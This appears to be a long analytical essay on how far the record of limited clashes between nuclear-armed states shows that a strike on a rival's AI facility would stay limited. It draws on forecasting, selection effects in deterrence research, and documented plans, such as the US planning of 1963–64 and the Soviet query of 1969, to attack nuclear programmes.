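Good forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened before. As Scoblic and Mandel wrote for CNN (2022), the base rate of nuclear war is zero but the risk obviously isn't. Scouras writes in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that analysts' estimates of the risk rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

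Some estimates count years instead of clashes, which makes the sample look larger. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, notes that 66 years without a general war between the great powers are compatible with any annual risk from zero to 4.4%. This range comes from the same formula with n = 66, so it applies equally to 66 years without nuclear war. But most of those years contained no direct clash between nuclear states, so they provide little evidence about what happens once a clash begins.

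In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares the 66 years without a nuclear war that he counts from 1955 to a coin that has come up tails 66 times in a row. He thinks an annual risk of 10% is too high, because the world would probably not have survived this long. At that rate, its chance of doing so would have been about one in a thousand. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because the world could then expect to get through about fifteen crises like the one over Cuba in the next thousand years. So he settles on about 1% a year. The record without a war supports only the upper limit, since the lower one depends on how dangerous he thinks a single near miss was.

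Hellman also uses the Concorde to show how easily one event can overturn a clean record. No passenger had died in a Concorde crash before July 2000, so by the usual statistics it was the safest airliner in the world. The fleet had made so few flights that after one fatal crash it ranked as the most dangerous by the same statistics.

Lundgren supplements the small record with prior probabilities. For the Cuban missile crisis, he averages two participants' estimates. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even, and his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at 1%. The average is about 21%, which Lundgren's model reduces to 11.5% because the crisis ended peacefully. After adding other crises and false alarms, he estimates that the Cold War carried a 44% chance of nuclear war. When he halves or doubles each of his seven main assumptions, the estimate falls to 7% if every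 change is optimistic and rises to 91% if every change is pessimistic. Lundgren warns that this isn't "a license to believe whatever one wishes", and he defends 44% as the best estimate from his evidence. His defense is reasonable, but a reader who starts from Bundy's 1% has little reason to accept that figure.

Wars in general are common enough to allow a better test, but even a long period with few of them proves little. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) compares the years from 1940 to 2003, in which only five large wars began, with simulated histories in which the risk of war never changes. Most of these histories contain a period at least as long and as peaceful. The length of the peace among the great powers since 1945 therefore doesn't by itself show that the risk has fallen, though the peace may have a cause, such as nuclear deterrence.

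Another approach is to use judgement instead of counting. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 specialists and 41 people with strong forecasting records for the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The expert committee behind the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) was more cautious and did not estimate the size of the risk. Its second volume (2024) explains how to build the probability of a scenario from a chain of conditional probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. This helps with the early steps, such as a border clash leading to air strikes, because they have occurred, but there are still no events from which to estimate the last step, from conventional fighting to nuclear use.

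Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues against estimating that likelihood at all. It says that past frequencies are useless for so rare an event, and that Bayesian estimates are only personal opinions, with no way to choose between Kennedy's and Bundy's. It recommends looking for ways that a war could start and closing them off. The commentary is right that the record cannot settle an argument about priors. But a leader who orders a strike accepts some risk of nuclear war, whether or not anyone has estimated it, and it is still useful to know that ten clashes without nuclear war would not rule out a one-in-five chance of it in each clash.

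### Clashes that are related or only partly relevant

So far we have counted each clash as one full, independent case, which overstates the evidence. The effective number of cases is the number of independent, fully relevant cases that would provide as much information as the actual clashes.

Three of the five clashes between regular forces involved India and Pakistan. All three arose from the dispute over Kashmir, and many of the same institutions made the decisions. If something peculiar to that rivalry keeps its clashes below the nuclear level, it may have limited all three, and the second and third would provide less evidence about nuclear states in general than the first did.

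Survey statisticians usually correct for related cases by dividing the number in a group, m, by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between members of the group. If r is 0.5, the three clashes between India and Pakistan count as 1.5. Adding Korea and the Sino-Soviet fighting makes 3.5 cases, and the upper bound on the risk rises from 45% to 58%. If r is 1, the three clashes count as one, which leaves three cases and a bound of 63%. The correction was designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide here, and five clashes are far too few to measure r. Korea and the Sino-Soviet fighting are not entirely separate either, since the Soviet Union fought in both.

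Related cases are less of a drawback for predicting the next clash between India and Pakistan, because three past clashes between those two countries are better evidence about it than three between other countries. But the India-Pakistan clashes are poor evidence about the United States and China, the pair that matters most in the debate about AI.

A separate problem is that past clashes may not closely resemble the event to be predicted. One simple way to allow for this is to give each clash a weight between 0 and 1, according to how similar it is to that event. Ten cases with a weight of one fifth each then count as two. The upper bound rises from 26% to 78%, the estimate from Laplace's rule from 8% to 25%, and the mean under Jeffreys' prior from 4.5% to 17%. These higher estimates don't show that a strike is dangerous, because both priors have a mean of 50% and weaker evidence leaves the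 estimates closer to it.

Nobody can calculate the right weight, but one fifth doesn't seem too low for a missile strike on a data centre, given how few past clashes reached a rival's undisputed territory. Lundgren has to make a similar judgement when he assumes that all other Cold War crises together carried as much nuclear risk as the Cuban missile crisis alone, so dozens of confrontations add just one case to his sample.

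The two discounts also multiply. If the five clashes count as 3.5 independent cases and each has a relevance of one fifth, the effective number is 0.7 and the upper bound is 99%, so the record rules out almost no level of risk.

Adding more cases helps only if they are relevant. A 2009 study by Robert Rauchhaus used a very large set of paired countries and concluded that pairs without nuclear weapons were at least 893,000 times as likely to go to war as pairs in which both states had them. Steward finds this unconvincing, partly because many of the pairs had little prospect of fighting each other, which biases the result, and partly because the method fails when the data contain no wars between nuclear states.

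Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller later used a technique designed for events that are rare or missing. The direction of their estimate depends on whether Kargil counts as a war, and Kargil is only about 100 battle deaths from the line between a war and a lesser dispute. If it doesn't count, pairs of countries without nuclear weapons are about 1.6 times as likely to fight a war as nuclear pairs, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 30. If it does, they are about half as likely, with an interval from 0.08 to 3.

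### Clashes as censored observations

All of these calculations consider only whether a clash went nuclear and ignore how violent it was. A planner usually asks the narrower question of how hard a state can hit a particular rival without crossing the rival's escalation threshold. Each clash that stayed below the threshold is a censored observation, because it shows only that the threshold is higher than the level of violence reached in that clash.

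Medical researchers often have data like this. If a patient is still alive when a study ends after five years, the researchers know that the patient survived for at least five years, but not for how long. They can still estimate survival times if other patients died during the study. If every patient is still alive at the end, an infinite lifespan fits the data best, and the researchers need other evidence to make a sensible estimate. A record in which no clash crossed the threshold has the same problem, because an infinitely high threshold fits it best.

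Suppose force is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and a pair of nuclear states, A, has fought at levels 10, 25 and 40 without a larger war. If A's threshold for a larger war is fixed, it must be above 40. The clash at 40 is enough to show this, so the clashes at 10 and 25 add no information. A threshold of 41 fits the record as well as a threshold of 95. The record therefore gives some evidence that an attack at level 30 would stay limited, but none that an attack at level 60 would.

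Suppose a second pair, B, has fought only once, at level 15. A's clashes set a lower bound on A's threshold but not on B's, so A's limited clash at level 40 doesn't show that level 30 is safe for B. Both records are consistent with B having a threshold of 20, in which case an attack at level 30 would start the larger war.

Even A's floor holds only if A's threshold stays fixed, because the threshold may have been unusually high during the clash at level 40. If the threshold varies at random from one clash to the next, the upper bound from the start of this section still applies, but only to the level of force that the clashes reached. Ten clashes at level 20 without a nuclear war suggest that the chance of a threshold below 20 is no more than 26%, but they put no limit on the chance that it lies between 20 and 60.

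A single scale of force is a simplification, because the same number of deaths can provoke different reactions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which experts discussed imaginary crises that each began with 25 deaths. Experts discussing Russia and North Korea tended to ask who had died and where. Those discussing China were more interested in how people had died, and some thought that one American strike that killed many Chinese would be much more escalatory than a long exchange that killed the same number. The organisers caution that the difference may come from the choice of experts, since each workshop had a different group. If that view of China is right, a single missile strike on a crowded data centre could be more provocative than its death toll would suggest, and clashes in which soldiers died over several weeks would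 be a poor guide to the response.

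## How leaders' choices decide which clashes occur

Past clashes are probably not a fair sample, because leaders tend to avoid the ones they expect to go badly. Political scientists worked out much of the logic of this strategic selection in the late 1980s and the 1990s, while debating the simpler question of how often threats prevent attacks.

### A dispute over 58 crises

The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett listed 58 crises since 1885 in which one state threatened another and a third state, the defender, threatened to fight on the victim's behalf. They were studying immediate deterrence, which discourages a rival from attacking after it has made a challenge. (General deterrence discourages the challenge itself.) Huth and Russett judged that the defender's threat had worked in 34 of the 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein then reviewed most of the same crises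 and accepted only ten as genuine tests of deterrence, with at most two successes.

In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein (1990) identify two deterrence successes. An American warning kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, and an Egyptian warning kept Israel from attacking Syria in May 1967. Neither is a strong example, because the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid, not to fight, and Lebow and Stein thought the Egyptian success was partial or short-lived.

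Fearon (2002) points out in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that Huth and Russett defined successful deterrence in essentially the same way as Lebow and Stein. The two pairs disagreed about how to tell whether a state had been serious. Huth and Russett looked at what governments visibly did, such as moving troops or announcing that they would fight. Lebow and Stein wanted evidence, preferably from documents, that the challenger really intended to attack and the defender to resist. They dropped Iraq's 1961 threat to Kuwait, for example, because it was probably a bluff.

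Other researchers also had trouble classifying crises. One study counts the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, a small island that Taiwan held off the Chinese coast, as a success for deterrence, another counts it as a failure, and a third leaves it out as not acute enough. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* presents a later data set that adds compromise as a category between success and failure. This helps with crises like Munich in 1938, when Britain and France used both threats and concessions to try to prevent a German attack on Czechoslovakia.

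Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, had already made a more basic criticism. Several books had used detailed histories of crises to argue that deterrence often fails because leaders don't weigh costs and benefits as the theory expects. Achen and Snidal value such histories as a source of ideas, but consider them too biased to be of any use as tests of the theory. One reason is that a crisis begins only after general deterrence has failed, so a researcher who studies only crises misses the cases in which it succeeded.

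They criticized people who thought deterrence worked badly, but their criticism applies equally to people reassured by limited clashes, because that evidence leaves out the attacks that fear of escalation prevented.

### How Fearon's model works

James Fearon thought that the two counts differed because of the way leaders enter crises. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, models a crisis as four decisions:

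1. The challenger makes a threat or leaves things as they are.
2. The defender answers with a threat of its own, for example by mobilising troops, or does nothing.
3. The challenger attacks or backs down.
4. If the challenger attacks, the defender fights or gives up whatever is in dispute.

Each state knows how bad a war would be for itself but can only guess how bad it would be for the other. Without this uncertainty, a challenger would never make a threat that it would later have to withdraw. Any challenger that came forward despite expecting resistance would be ready for war, so the defender's counterthreat would always fail.

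Before the crisis, the challenger has a prior belief about the chance that the defender would rather fight than concede. The model assumes that the defender's loss from a war is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, so this chance is the value of the prize to the defender divided by that maximum. If the prize is worth 20 to the defender and the loss could be anything from 0 to 100, the defender would prefer to fight only when the loss is below 20, so the chance is 20%.

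Leaders next decide whether to challenge. Those who threaten in public and then back down look weak at home, and Fearon calls this political damage an audience cost. In a simplified version of his calculation, a prize is worth 10 to the challenger and backing down means a loss of 5. An opportunist doesn't intend to fight and would back down if the defender resisted. If the chance of resistance is 20%, the opportunist can expect to gain 7 from a threat (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5), so it makes one. If the chance is 80%, the opportunist can expect to lose 2, so it stays out. A determined challenger, for whom even a war would be worth 3, can still expect to gain 4.4. So when resistance looks likely, only determined challengers come forward.

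The audience cost also makes a threat informative. A public threat is some evidence that a state means it, because a bluffer is more likely to back down and incur the cost than a state that is ready to fight. The same reasoning applies to the defender. A weak defender may bluff against an opportunist, but against a challenger that looks determined, a bluff is likely to end in a public retreat, so a defender that still mobilises probably means to fight. Fearon compares the process to a filter, because the less motivated states tend to drop out at each step.

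The defender's threats are most credible in crises where the challenger expected resistance from the start, and in those crises the challenger has already decided that the prize is worth a fight. So across a set of crises, the most credible immediate threats fail most often. Credibility doesn't cause these failures, and in any single crisis a more credible threat would still work better. Similarly, patients on a hospital's strongest drug can die most often because doctors reserve it for the sickest.

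The filter can explain why Lebow and Stein found so few successes. They included only crises in which both sides had clearly been serious, and those were the crises in which deterrence was most likely to fail. Their low success rate therefore does not prove their conclusion that leaders are irrational. Huth and Russett's higher rate does not show how well deterrence works in general either, because neither list includes the challenges that never came.

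Fearon checked the argument against Huth's data. An alliance between the defender and the threatened state is visible before a crisis and should discourage opportunists, so the model predicts that the defender's threats will fail more often when the two are allied. The data matched this prediction, and threats also failed more often when the two states were close together. Trade was an exception. Defenders that traded more with the threatened state were more likely to fight for it, as expected, but their threats were also more likely to succeed.

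Challengers also choose what to fight over. In 19 of the 58 crises, the defender's side had an above-average advantage in the forces it could quickly mobilise, and its threat worked in 16 of them. Fearon's explanation is that weak states challenge strong ones only over things the strong state may not care much about, such as a distant colony, and so give up easily when it turns out that the strong state does care. He thinks this is more likely than the usual explanation, that the challenger gave up because it realised it was outgunned.

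Attackers of nuclear-armed states may likewise have chosen targets outside their rivals' vital interests, such as an uninhabited island in 1969 and alleged militant camps in 2019 and 2025. If leaders usually avoid a nuclear rival's vital interests, past clashes provide little information about attacks on those interests. A government that believed its leading AI project would decide its future would presumably consider that project a vital interest.

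### Germany in 1903 and 1914

Fearon illustrates the model with two crises that Germany entered. In 1903 Germany was using gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts and compensate Germans who had lost property in a civil war. The American secretary of state had told the Germans that the United States would not oppose force as long as nobody took territory, so they expected no resistance. The United States then concentrated a powerful fleet in the Caribbean, and President Theodore Roosevelt and his diplomats hinted at trouble. These were not very credible signs that Roosevelt would go to war, and historians still argue about whether he issued an ultimatum. But Germany agreed to arbitration, probably because it had never cared enough about the debts to fight the United States over them.

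In July 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, knowing Russia might fight. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his assistant that a war confined to Serbia and a wider war against Russia and France were about equally likely. He thought Britain might also join, though this was less likely. Soon after Russia began to mobilise, the Germans believed it would fight. Russia's threat was far more credible than Roosevelt's, but it did not stop the Germans because they had accepted the risk of war with Russia at the start.

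Britain's position in 1914 was closer to that of the United States in 1903. German leaders had not expected Britain to fight, and they doubted its warnings until it declared war. A British warning on 29 July did make Bethmann cable Vienna twice to urge restraint, but by then it was too late. Fearon calls this evidence supportive but not decisive, partly because nobody can know what an earlier British warning would have done.

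The peaceful outcome of the 1903 crisis did not show how much risk German leaders would accept when they cared more. An analyst who knew only about that crisis might have concluded that Germany backs down when a great power mobilises against it, which would have been a reasonable summary of 1903 but badly wrong about 1914. The important difference was how much risk German leaders had accepted before each crisis began.

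### A hundred opportunities to strike

A hypothetical example shows how far strategic selection can distort a record of strikes. Suppose leaders have had 100 opportunities to strike a nuclear-armed rival. In 60 of them, a strike would have a 2% chance of escalating to a large war, and in the other 40 the chance would be 30%. Leaders can usually tell the two kinds apart, so they strike in 30 of the low-risk cases and only 2 of the high-risk ones.

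| | Mild | Dangerous | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Chance that a strike escalates | 2% | 30% | 13.2% |
| Strikes that leaders make | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Expected large wars from those strikes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The 32 strikes would lead to 1.2 large wars on average, a rate of 3.75%. If leaders had struck at every opportunity, the rate would have been 13.2%, about three and a half times as high. The chance that all 32 strikes stay limited is about 27% (0.98 to the power of 30, times 0.7 squared). If leaders had instead picked 32 of the 100 opportunities at random, that chance would have been about 1%.

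An analyst who saw 32 strikes and no large war could apply the usual formula and be 95% confident that the risk was below 9%. That is true of the strikes leaders tend to make, but the risk is 30% in 40 of the 100 cases, and only two of the 32 strikes came from those 40.

This selection effect can arise even if leaders make no mistakes and historians hide nothing. As leaders get better at recognising danger, the record looks safer and contains less information about the dangerous cases. If they had avoided all 40, the rate among their strikes would have been 2%.

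### How the record could exaggerate the danger

Strategic selection can also have the opposite effect, making observed crises more dangerous than the average dispute in which nobody made a threat. Leaders usually need a reason to strike besides apparent safety, and the disputes that give them a strong reason may be the ones in which the rival is most determined to hit back. Fearon's filter can also make observed crises more dangerous, because it removes the states that don't care much and the ones left are unusually determined.

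Suppose leaders see little point in the mild strikes and make only 6 of the 60, but care enough about the dangerous ones to make 20 of the 40. The expected rate among their strikes is then 23.5%, compared with 13.2% for all opportunities, so their record would exaggerate the average risk.

Fearon expects threats to work less well between old adversaries, because a previous crisis shows that there is at least one issue over which both sides will run serious risks. If India and Pakistan are unusually ready to fight, then their clashes stopping short of nuclear war is more reassuring about other pairs of countries than it would otherwise be.

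Whether the record makes strikes look too safe or too dangerous depends on how the chance that leaders strike varies with the risk. If s is the chance of a strike in a given situation and p is the chance that the strike would escalate, then:

average risk among actual strikes = average risk across all opportunities + Cov(s, p) / average s

The covariance, Cov(s, p), is negative if leaders strike less often where the risk is higher and positive if they strike more often there. In the cautious version of the example it is about −0.03 and the average of s is 0.32, so selection lowers the average risk by 9.45 percentage points, from 13.2% to 3.75%. Even the sign of the bias depends on how well leaders could judge the risk, how much it influenced them, and whether the targets they most wanted to hit were also the most dangerous.

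Researchers can sometimes work out the direction of a bias. Achen and Snidal imagine a study which finds that an alliance with the same superpower makes war between two countries 10 percentage points less likely. If half of the pairs in the study had no quarrel and would never have fought, the effect among the other half must be 20 points, so the study underestimates it. Researchers can work this out because they know how the irrelevant pairs got into the data. The effect of selection is much harder to trace in nuclear clashes, because leaders' private thinking determined which ones occurred.

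The absence of any nuclear war is weak evidence about which pattern holds. If large wars were nuclear wars, the chance of five clashes in a row without one would be 83% under the cautious pattern and 26% under the determined one. The record therefore fits the cautious pattern better, and under that pattern it understates the danger. But the record would fit better still if the risk were low everywhere, and five clashes are too few to settle which explanation is right.

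### Would leaders choose AI strikes as carefully?

A good argument for still relying on the record is that a planner needs to know only the risk of the kind of strike that leaders would actually order, not the average risk of every possible strike. Leaders would presumably consider an attack on a rival's data centre at least as carefully as their predecessors considered earlier attacks. In the cautious example, such a strike would belong with the 32 that leaders made, so the relevant risk would be 3.75%, not 13.2%.

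I think this reply is largely right for an outside observer. A forecaster who hears that a strike is about to happen, and knows nothing else about it, should assume that somebody has weighed the danger. The reply is much weaker for the leader who has to decide. The 32 strikes were mostly safe because leaders worried about escalation and decided against striking in 38 of the 40 dangerous cases. A leader who worries less because of this record gives up the caution that produced it. If leaders struck in half of the dangerous cases as well as half of the mild ones, the expected rate would return to 13.2%.

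The reply also assumes that leaders would accept no more risk in an AI strike than they did in earlier clashes, which may be false if they are driven by fear of permanent defeat. The greater the loss a strike would prevent, the higher the risk of war worth accepting. Suppose a strike has a 60% chance of working. In an ordinary border quarrel, the loss it would prevent might be a twentieth of the loss from a large war. The limit, qD/W, is then 3%, so the leader would accept the mild strikes in the example and refuse the dangerous ones. If the leader expects a rival with superior AI to dominate the country for good, and thinks this would be 60% as bad as a large war, the limit rises to 36%, and the same leader would accept both kinds of strike without being any less careful.

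Political scientists have studied this fear as a cause of preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects a growing rival to impose worse terms later. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that such wars should be rare because a fight to the finish is so destructive that leaders should prefer almost any bargain, except in extreme situations. If he is right, there may be few strikes on AI facilities, but the leaders who ordered them would be the ones who thought their situation was extreme. Past clashes would then be a poor guide to how much risk those leaders had accepted.

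Gartzke's account also suggests why such a strike might not end the conflict. He describes a state that cripples its rival's long-term development because it fears falling behind. The rival then falls behind instead, and the attacker can't credibly promise not to take advantage. Gartzke wasn't writing about AI, but a country that had just lost years of AI progress to a missile strike could reason the same way and decide to keep fighting.

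A frightened leader would still prefer a safe strike to a dangerous one, and might try sabotage or a cyberattack first. This would reduce the number of missile strikes, but not necessarily the risk of each one. The remaining missile strikes would tend to be those ordered after safer methods had failed, or when there was no time to try them.

Careful leaders can also misjudge a target that nobody has struck before. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) report some evidence that crises are most volatile in their early stages, because the two sides often don't yet understand each other's red lines or how the other will see their actions. Before the 2025 strikes, India could learn from its earlier, smaller attacks on Pakistan, but American and Chinese leaders have no similar series of attacks on each other's territory. In the example, leaders avoid the dangerous strikes only because they can recognise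 them. If they couldn't, they would strike at the same rate in both kinds of case, and the expected risk of each strike would be 13.2% however few they ordered.

In Fearon's model, a challenger that has misjudged its rival can still back down, because it sees the rival's response before deciding whether to attack. Germany did so in 1903. In a surprise missile strike, the attacker learns how much the rival cares only after destroying the target building. An ultimatum would restore the chance to back down, but it would also give the rival time to strengthen its air defences or move the work done there elsewhere.

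### What statistical corrections assume

Statisticians use selection models to analyze data filtered by people's choices. The usual model, which builds on the economist James Heckman's work in the 1970s, has two equations. One predicts whether a case enters the data, such as whether a leader strikes, and the other predicts the outcome, such as whether the strike escalates. Each equation includes the influences the researcher can measure, like the military balance, and an error term for everything else, like a leader's private intelligence about the enemy. The model also estimates the correlation between the two error terms. If leaders tend to strike when some hidden factor makes escalation unlikely, the correlation is negative, and the researcher can allow for it.

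*Strategy and Selection in International Relations* (Signorino 2002) examines the selection model that researchers most often use for yes-or-no outcomes. The model assumes that the error terms follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) and that each measured influence always pushes the decision in the same direction. Signorino objects mainly to the second assumption, because leaders who anticipate the enemy's response don't behave that way. As a target becomes more willing to fight, war may at first become more likely because the target resists more often, and then less likely because attackers stay away. The standard model can't reproduce this rise and fall.

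To test how much this matters, Signorino generated thousands of artificial cases in which states anticipated each other and the hidden factors were correlated. He then analysed them with two simpler models. The standard model ignored the anticipation, and the other ignored the correlation. Ignoring the anticipation generally led to worse results. The standard model did clearly better only when the states knew almost nothing about each other's preferences. Signorino admits that the comparison may seem to favour his own approach, since he created the data with a model of the same kind, but argues that most theories of deterrence assume that states anticipate each other.

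Signorino explains why researchers can't avoid the problem by limiting their conclusions to the cases they studied, as some try to do. When selection is related to the outcome, the hidden factors no longer average to zero among the selected cases, so the estimated effect of each cause can be wrong even for those cases.

Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, applied a strategic model to Huth's crises. The model correctly predicted over 96% of the potential attackers' decisions and over 93% of the outcomes. Despite this close fit, it leaves out the challenger's decision to make the threat that created each crisis, because they lacked the data to include it. They warn that selection effects may remain, and suspect that this is why alliances with the defender still seem to make an attack more likely.

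Selection models are much harder to apply to clashes between nuclear-armed states. They require information about the opportunities that leaders passed up, and nobody has a full list of those. They also require outcomes that vary, and no clash has led to nuclear use. A researcher could study smaller kinds of escalation instead, since some clashes escalated and others didn't, but five clashes are far too few to estimate two equations and a correlation.

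Gartzke argues that even good data would leave much of the question unanswered. He imagines two states that can either divide $100 or fight for all of it. Each has an even chance of winning, and a war costs each of them $20, so fighting is worth $30 to each and both would prefer any split that gives them more than that. They fight only if one of them misjudges the other. Suppose that state A doesn't know how much a war would cost state B, and makes a single demand. If B's cost is lower than A thought, the demand may be too high, and then B will fight. A would have asked for less if it had known B's cost, so whether war occurs depends on something that neither A nor a researcher with the same information can observe.

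Gartzke concludes that, among states that are ready to fight, predictions of which crises will become wars may be little better than tossing a coin. The even odds come from his assumption that a state, A, sets its demand to suit the average opponent. If the cost of war to its opponent, B, could be anything from $0 to $50, A would ask for $75 and B would fight half the time. But A would do better on average by asking for $65, and B would then fight only 30% of the time. Cautious states can therefore make war less frequent, and nuclear-armed states have strong reasons to be cautious. Gartzke's more important point still holds, because A's caution doesn't help anyone predict which of the remaining disputes will end in war.

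Historians can sometimes judge the risks of a clash better than the leaders they study, because archives may reveal what each side privately believed. Gartzke warns that it is tempting to infer a state's resolve from the fact that it fought. Inferring that a past strike carried little risk because the rival didn't escalate would be just as circular.

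## Strikes that were planned or considered but not carried out

Strikes that leaders considered but rejected are missing from the record of clashes, though some are documented in government archives. A government that considers bombing a rival usually orders studies, holds meetings and consults its allies, and historians can sometimes read the documents decades later. These documents help explain how close leaders came to attacking and why they held back. But they can't show how the rival would have responded, so even a complete archive would reveal only how dangerous a strike looked to the people who rejected it.

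### Counting attacks that never happened

Nuclear programmes are probably the closest historical parallel to AI projects as targets, because governments have feared that a rival's bomb would put them at a lasting disadvantage. In 2010 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps published a dataset of cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear programme. They count any state-approved use of force against a facility linked to a nuclear weapons programme as an attack if its aim was to delay the bomb. By that definition, 16 attacks took place between 1942 and 2007.

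Most attacks on nuclear sites happened during wars, as Fuhrmann explains in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. For example, Allied forces attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s. Outside a continuing war, states have bombed nuclear sites only a few times.

The attacks that states considered but didn't make are more varied. Some involved detailed military plans, while others went little further than a question to another government. Egypt had plans in 1967 to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear facility. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but got no encouragement. South Korea considered raiding North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon in 1991.

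Fuhrmann finds that states are more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another state's nuclear programme when the two have fought before and when the other state is highly authoritarian. For instance, Israel never raided Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had not fought a major war. He also gives examples of leaders who held back because they feared a large war or doubted that the bombing would work. But he notes that many of the factors related to the downsides of an attack and its chance of success were not statistically significant.

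This last result is mildly reassuring for anyone who relies on past clashes, because if leaders decide mainly by how much they fear the rival's programme, the strikes they carry out may be no safer than the ones they reject. But the evidence is weak because it comes from attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so it leaves out the risk of nuclear retaliation, which would worry a leader most. Leaders can also discuss a dangerous attack with little risk and later drop it, so a study that counts considered attacks together with real ones may miss the stage at which fear of escalation matters.

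Researchers also disagree about what counts as considering an attack. Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, discusses a stricter test proposed by the political scientist Rachel Whitlark. It requires a leader to visibly involve part of the security bureaucracy and request studies of the attack's feasibility. By this test, five American presidents never considered force against a clear nuclear threat, including Lyndon Johnson over China and George W. Bush over Syria.

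Volpe doubts the verdict on Johnson, who inherited studies that Kennedy had ordered and so didn't need to request any. The verdict on Bush is also debatable. In 2007 Israel's prime minister asked him to bomb a Syrian reactor, and Fuhrmann quotes Bush's memoirs, in which he judges the mission militarily easy but expects "severe blowback". Depending on the definition, this is either a rejected strike or not a case at all. With so few cases, such classification choices can change any estimate of how often leaders reject strikes.

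### American plans against China, 1963–64

The best-documented rejected strike is one the United States considered against China's nuclear facilities. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and an official who had worked for him recalled him wondering aloud whether an unmarked aircraft could destroy the facilities, since there were only "a couple". In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified documents to trace what his government did about the idea.

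In July 1963 the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to plan a conventional attack that would set back China's nuclear programme as far as possible. Their plan, finished in December, needed many flights, which is probably why they also suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Meanwhile, the CIA and Taiwan discussed commando raids. Kennedy was doubtful, and asked whether aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men so far into China would be shot down.

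After Kennedy's death, State Department planner Robert Johnson compared the options in a top-secret study of April 1964. He saw advantages in an attack, since it might remove India's and Japan's main reason to build their own bombs. But the United States might not know where all the targets were, and China would probably rebuild within four or five years, perhaps underground and behind better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. If the United States bombed during a limited war in Laos or Vietnam, China or the Soviet Union could mistake the bombing for the start of a major attack on the mainland. Johnson concluded that the threat was not serious enough to justify these risks, because he expected a nuclear-armed China to remain cautious.

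President Johnson's senior advisers met on 15 September 1964 and decided to let China test its bomb rather than attack without provocation. They left open an attack if the United States and China were already fighting, or a joint attack with the Soviet Union. The president agreed the same day. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joint action, and on 16 October China exploded its first bomb.

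Burr and Richelson think the president rejected the attack mainly because he was averse to a confrontation with China. They base this partly on his conduct in Vietnam, where he avoided steps that might bring China into the war. He also had an election in November, his planners doubted that bombing would achieve much, and the Soviet Union had refused to help. He might therefore have rejected the attack even if he had been sure that China would not retaliate.

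American officials also misunderstood the target. The CIA assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and suspected it would come from a reactor at Baotou. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had written in his study might be impossible to complete. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the material for the first test untouched. Leaders who were this wrong about what a strike would achieve may have overestimated or underestimated its dangers just as badly.

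Some officials kept proposing attacks after the test, when both China and the United States had nuclear weapons. In November 1964 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear sites would be worth bombing if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. The following spring, navy officials suggested sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. The president ordered neither attack. These proposals are more relevant than the 1963 plans to a strike on a nuclear-armed rival, although China had barely any means of delivering a bomb at the time.

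### Soviet threats against China in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union raised the idea. On 18 August 1969, a few months after the border fighting at Zhenbao, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Burr (2001) published the American record of the conversation with other declassified documents from 1969.

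American officials disagreed about what the Soviet question meant. The State Department called it a curiosity and put the chance of a Soviet attack on China below fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, took it more seriously and wrote in the margin of a memo that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". The French foreign minister thought the Soviets were trying to frighten China into negotiating.

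The American documents contain several possible reasons for Soviet restraint. State Department specialists had pointed out in June that bombing the nuclear sites would not permanently remove the Chinese military threat, and intelligence analysts thought that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a full-scale war. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, had reportedly told a Pakistani visitor that China would answer a pre-emptive attack with a war without boundaries. The first two reasons are American guesses and the third is a Chinese threat, so none is the Soviets' own explanation. As Burr notes, only Soviet archives or officials' memories could settle whether the question was intimidation, a way to test reactions to real plans, or both.

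How the case should be counted depends on whether Soviet leaders were bluffing. If they were, they did not intend to strike, so fear of escalation did not prevent an attack. If they had a serious plan, 1969 is the clearest known case of a nuclear state considering an attack on a nuclear rival's most important technical programme and deciding against it.

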